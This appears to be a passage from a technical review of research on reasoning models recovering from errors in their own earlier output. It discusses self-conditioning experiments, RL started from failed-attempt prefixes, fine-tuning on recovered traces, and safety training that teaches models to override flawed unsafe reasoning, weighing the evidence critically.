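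Sinha and colleagues used a deliberately easy task to study mistakes in a model's own earlier answers. The model gets a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

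Models that answered without thinking did worse as the share of wrong answers in their history grew, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It also affected very large models. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct but got worse as it filled with errors. Asking models to check their answers helped only partly.

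Qwen3 models with thinking turned on behaved differently. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. RL may have made the models pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the context. Alternatively, the conversation format may have protected the models by removing the thinking from earlier turns, so that they approach each turn afresh. In their thinking, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier history also reduced the problem in models that don't think, which shows that this kind of protection can work without RL.

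Two further points count against crediting RL with the whole effect. The same Qwen3 models did self-condition with thinking turned off, and according to Li and Goyal, several of the smaller ones learned to reason by distillation rather than through RL of their own. Thinking seems to help here, but the experiment doesn't show that a model needs RL to benefit from it.

The test also measures something slightly different from recovery, because it counts a turn as correct if the model updates the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. A model that makes no new mistakes can score perfectly without correcting any old ones.

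### Starting RL from failed attempts

If RL trains recovery by exposing a model to its own mistakes, it should work better when the model meets more of them. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* tests this directly. The problem it addresses is that GRPO learns almost nothing from questions the model nearly always gets right. If *p* is the model's success rate on a question, the question's weight in training is proportional to

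$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is 0.5 for a question the model solves half the time and 0.09 for one it solves 127 times in 128. For the easier question, 88% of groups of 16 attempts contain no failure, so every attempt in those groups scores zero relative to the group's average.

The researchers worked with R1-Qwen-1.5B and the roughly 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They proceeded as follows:

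1. They sampled 128 attempts at every problem and selected the 2,147 problems that the model had solved 121 to 127 times.
2. For each of these, they took one failed attempt and cut it at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length.
3. They sampled 32 continuations from each cut and kept the opening from which the model succeeded closest to half the time.
4. They ran RL with the model always starting from that opening instead of from the bare question.

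In a cheaper version, they skipped the third step and cut every failed attempt at the halfway point.

Training on failed openings raised average accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 40.6% to 44.5%, or to 44.3% with the version that uses less compute. Ordinary RL on the same easy training problems reached only 40.7%. Ordinary RL on an equal number of new problems, which the model solved about half the time, reached 44.0%. Failed openings made the easy problems about as useful for training as new, harder ones. When progress stopped, the researchers collected new failures from the improved model and trained again, which raised the average to 45.0%.

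The recovery test compared five versions of the model on 131 problems. Each version continued from the opening of one of its own failed attempts and, separately, from that of one of its correct attempts. The table shows accuracy when the opening was 30% of the attempt.

| Version | From the question | From a failed attempt | From a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
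| Ordinary RL, same easy problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary RL, new harder problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| RL from failed openings, chosen by success rate | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| RL from failed openings, cut at half | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

All five versions did worse as they were given more of a failed attempt. The two versions trained on failed openings lost 6.5 and 3.3 points at the 30% mark, compared with 12.0 points for the original model, and they also lost less at the other lengths.

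Ordinary RL improved the model's benchmark scores but not its recovery. After a failed opening, the trained model lost 16.9 points, more than the original model did. It had many opportunities to learn recovery in the way the hypothesis proposes, because at first it failed about half of its attempts on the harder problems.

The researchers describe the smaller benefit from correct openings as a mild trade-off, and it is largely a consequence of the better recovery. For a single question and openings of a fixed length, the expected loss after a failed attempt's opening is the variance of the openings' success rates divided by the average failure rate, as in the prefix dominance trap. The expected gain after a correct attempt's opening is the same variance divided by the average success rate. Both shrink when the result depends less on how the attempt began, so at the same overall accuracy,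 a model that loses less from bad openings also gains less from good ones. The formulas fit this experiment only roughly, because the researchers cut attempts at a share of their length and averaged over questions of different difficulty. Still, a smaller gain doesn't by itself mean that the model abandons correct reasoning.

A more serious problem is that each version continued its own failed attempts. RL may have changed where the mistakes occur as well as how the model responds to them. If a trained model tends to go wrong later, the first 30% of each failed attempt will contain fewer mistakes, and the model will seem to recover better than it does. Giving all five versions the same failed openings would rule this out, though those openings would be off-policy for most of them.

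### Learning recovery by imitation

Models can also train on their own failed openings without RL. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had distilled Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters attempt 3,000 difficult mathematics problems eight times each. They kept the first half of each failed attempt, sampled five continuations from it, and selected those that reached the right answer. They then fine-tuned the models to produce these continuations when given the failed first half, but not to write the failed half itself.

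For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of their own correct traces. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Before | Own correct traces | Recovered traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| 7B, Minerva (mathematics) | 37.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench (coding) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 36.5% |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
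| 14B, Minerva (mathematics) | 43.8% | 47.4% | 50.7% |
| 14B, LiveCodeBench (coding) | 48.3% | 53.1% | 55.3% |

Training on recovered traces worked better throughout, but in most cases training on ordinary correct traces already gave more than half of the improvement. The two training sets also differ in difficulty, because recovered traces come only from problems the model failed at least once, while the correct traces include problems it always solved. Harder problems might explain the better results without any improvement in recovery.

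Chen, Gao and colleagues also argue that their method keeps improving with more data, whereas performance collapses when models are trained on more correct traces. When they increased the training set from 8,000 to 10,000 correct traces, the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 35.3% to 30.0%. But accuracy with their own method fell similarly, from 40.0% to 33.3%, unless the larger set included traces from a second round, in which they resampled failed recoveries. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so neither fall is strong evidence of a general pattern.

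The evidence that the model learned to recover is indirect. On AIME 2024 problems, it wrote "I was wrong" 88 times after training on recovered traces and 60 times after training on correct traces. It wrote "reconsider" 66 and 29 times, respectively. These counts don't show whether it had found a real mistake, and models often express doubt about correct work. Also, the first half of a failed attempt may not contain a mistake, in which case the continuation teaches ordinary problem-solving rather than recovery.

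Still, the results are more encouraging than those of Kang and colleagues, who found no benefit from adding traces that correct another model's mistakes. Here the mistakes were the model's own, and it didn't have to learn to write them.

### Recovery from unsafe reasoning

Researchers have used the same idea to make models safer. Once a reasoning model starts reasoning towards a harmful response, it often goes on to give one. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, trained models with RL, starting some traces with flawed reasoning from another model. This reasoning leaned towards complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. To earn a high reward, the model had to override the opening and respond appropriately.

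Compared with ordinary RL on the same requests, this method, called RECAP, made models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The models also improved on requests with no inserted reasoning, including ones that disguise a harmful purpose. They maintained their performance in mathematics, although Peng and colleagues inserted no flawed reasoning into the mathematics problems used in training.

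Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that a fixed set of openings from another model can't cover the mistakes a model will make, especially as they change during training. In their method, a second model checks the traces during RL and marks where the reasoning becomes unsafe. The trained model later restarts from its own recent failures, truncated at that point.

They compared the methods by the share of safe responses to a collection of disguised harmful requests. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL reached 82.8%, RECAP 80.2% and their own method 95.1%. With R1-Llama-8B, the figures were 87.8%, 93.0% and 94.6%, so the advantage over RECAP depends heavily on the model.

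These results favour training on a model's own failures, but the two methods differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues cut each trace where it first becomes unsafe, keep replacing old failures with new ones, and use the stored failures before ordinary requests. Testing openings from another model under the same conditions would show how much of the advantage comes from using the model's own failures.

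### General recovery or practice with the test format

A model that trains on inserted openings might learn to distrust openings without getting better at finding mistakes. The experiment with failed openings could have this problem, because in both training and testing the inserted text came from failed attempts at competition mathematics and appeared at the start of the model's reasoning. The training also raised benchmark scores, so it helped outside this format, but better recovery may not be the reason, since ordinary RL on new problems raised the scores almost as much without improving recovery.

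RECAP offers somewhat better evidence of a general effect, since it improved responses to requests without inserted reasoning. But the training also rewarded safe responses directly, and both the training and the tests concerned safety. It is unknown whether practice at overriding unsafe reasoning helps a model correct a wrong step in algebra.

Ordinary RL doesn't insert mistakes during training, so it avoids the problem of the training format matching the test format. Practice with the test therefore can't explain why Qwen3-4B makes better choices after a wrong action or why AM-Thinking-32B's students recover better.

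The two experiments on R1-Qwen-1.5B suggest that these gains may not extend to every kind of mistake. Ordinary RL on the DeepScaleR problems turned this model into DeepScaleR-1.5B, which recovered from off-topic passages 22 points more often. The experiment with failed openings also applied ordinary RL to R1-Qwen-1.5B, using "new harder problems" from the same collection, but the resulting model was no better at continuing its own failed attempts. The difference might come from the amount of training, since the second experiment used only 2,147 of the problems. Another possible explanation is that ordinary RL mainly teaches a model to return to the question, which would be enough to escape an off-topic passage but not to find a mistake in reasoning that addresses the right question.

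RL can also repair the effects of bad training data. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics solutions containing errors they had inserted. When all the examples were corrupted, the share of problems the model solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 44% to 14%. GRPO then brought the share to about 60%, as it did after fine-tuning on correct solutions. The model started each problem from a clean question, so the result doesn't show whether it could recover from a mistake partway through.

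To find out how general the gains are, researchers could train two copies of R1-Qwen-1.5B with the same amount of RL, one starting from bare questions and the other from its own failed openings. They could then test both on off-topic passages, single wrong steps and a shared set of failed attempts, each with a correct insertion as a control. If practice on failed openings helped only with failed openings, the model would have learned the format. Helping with wrong steps later in the trace too would be much better evidence of a general ability to recover.
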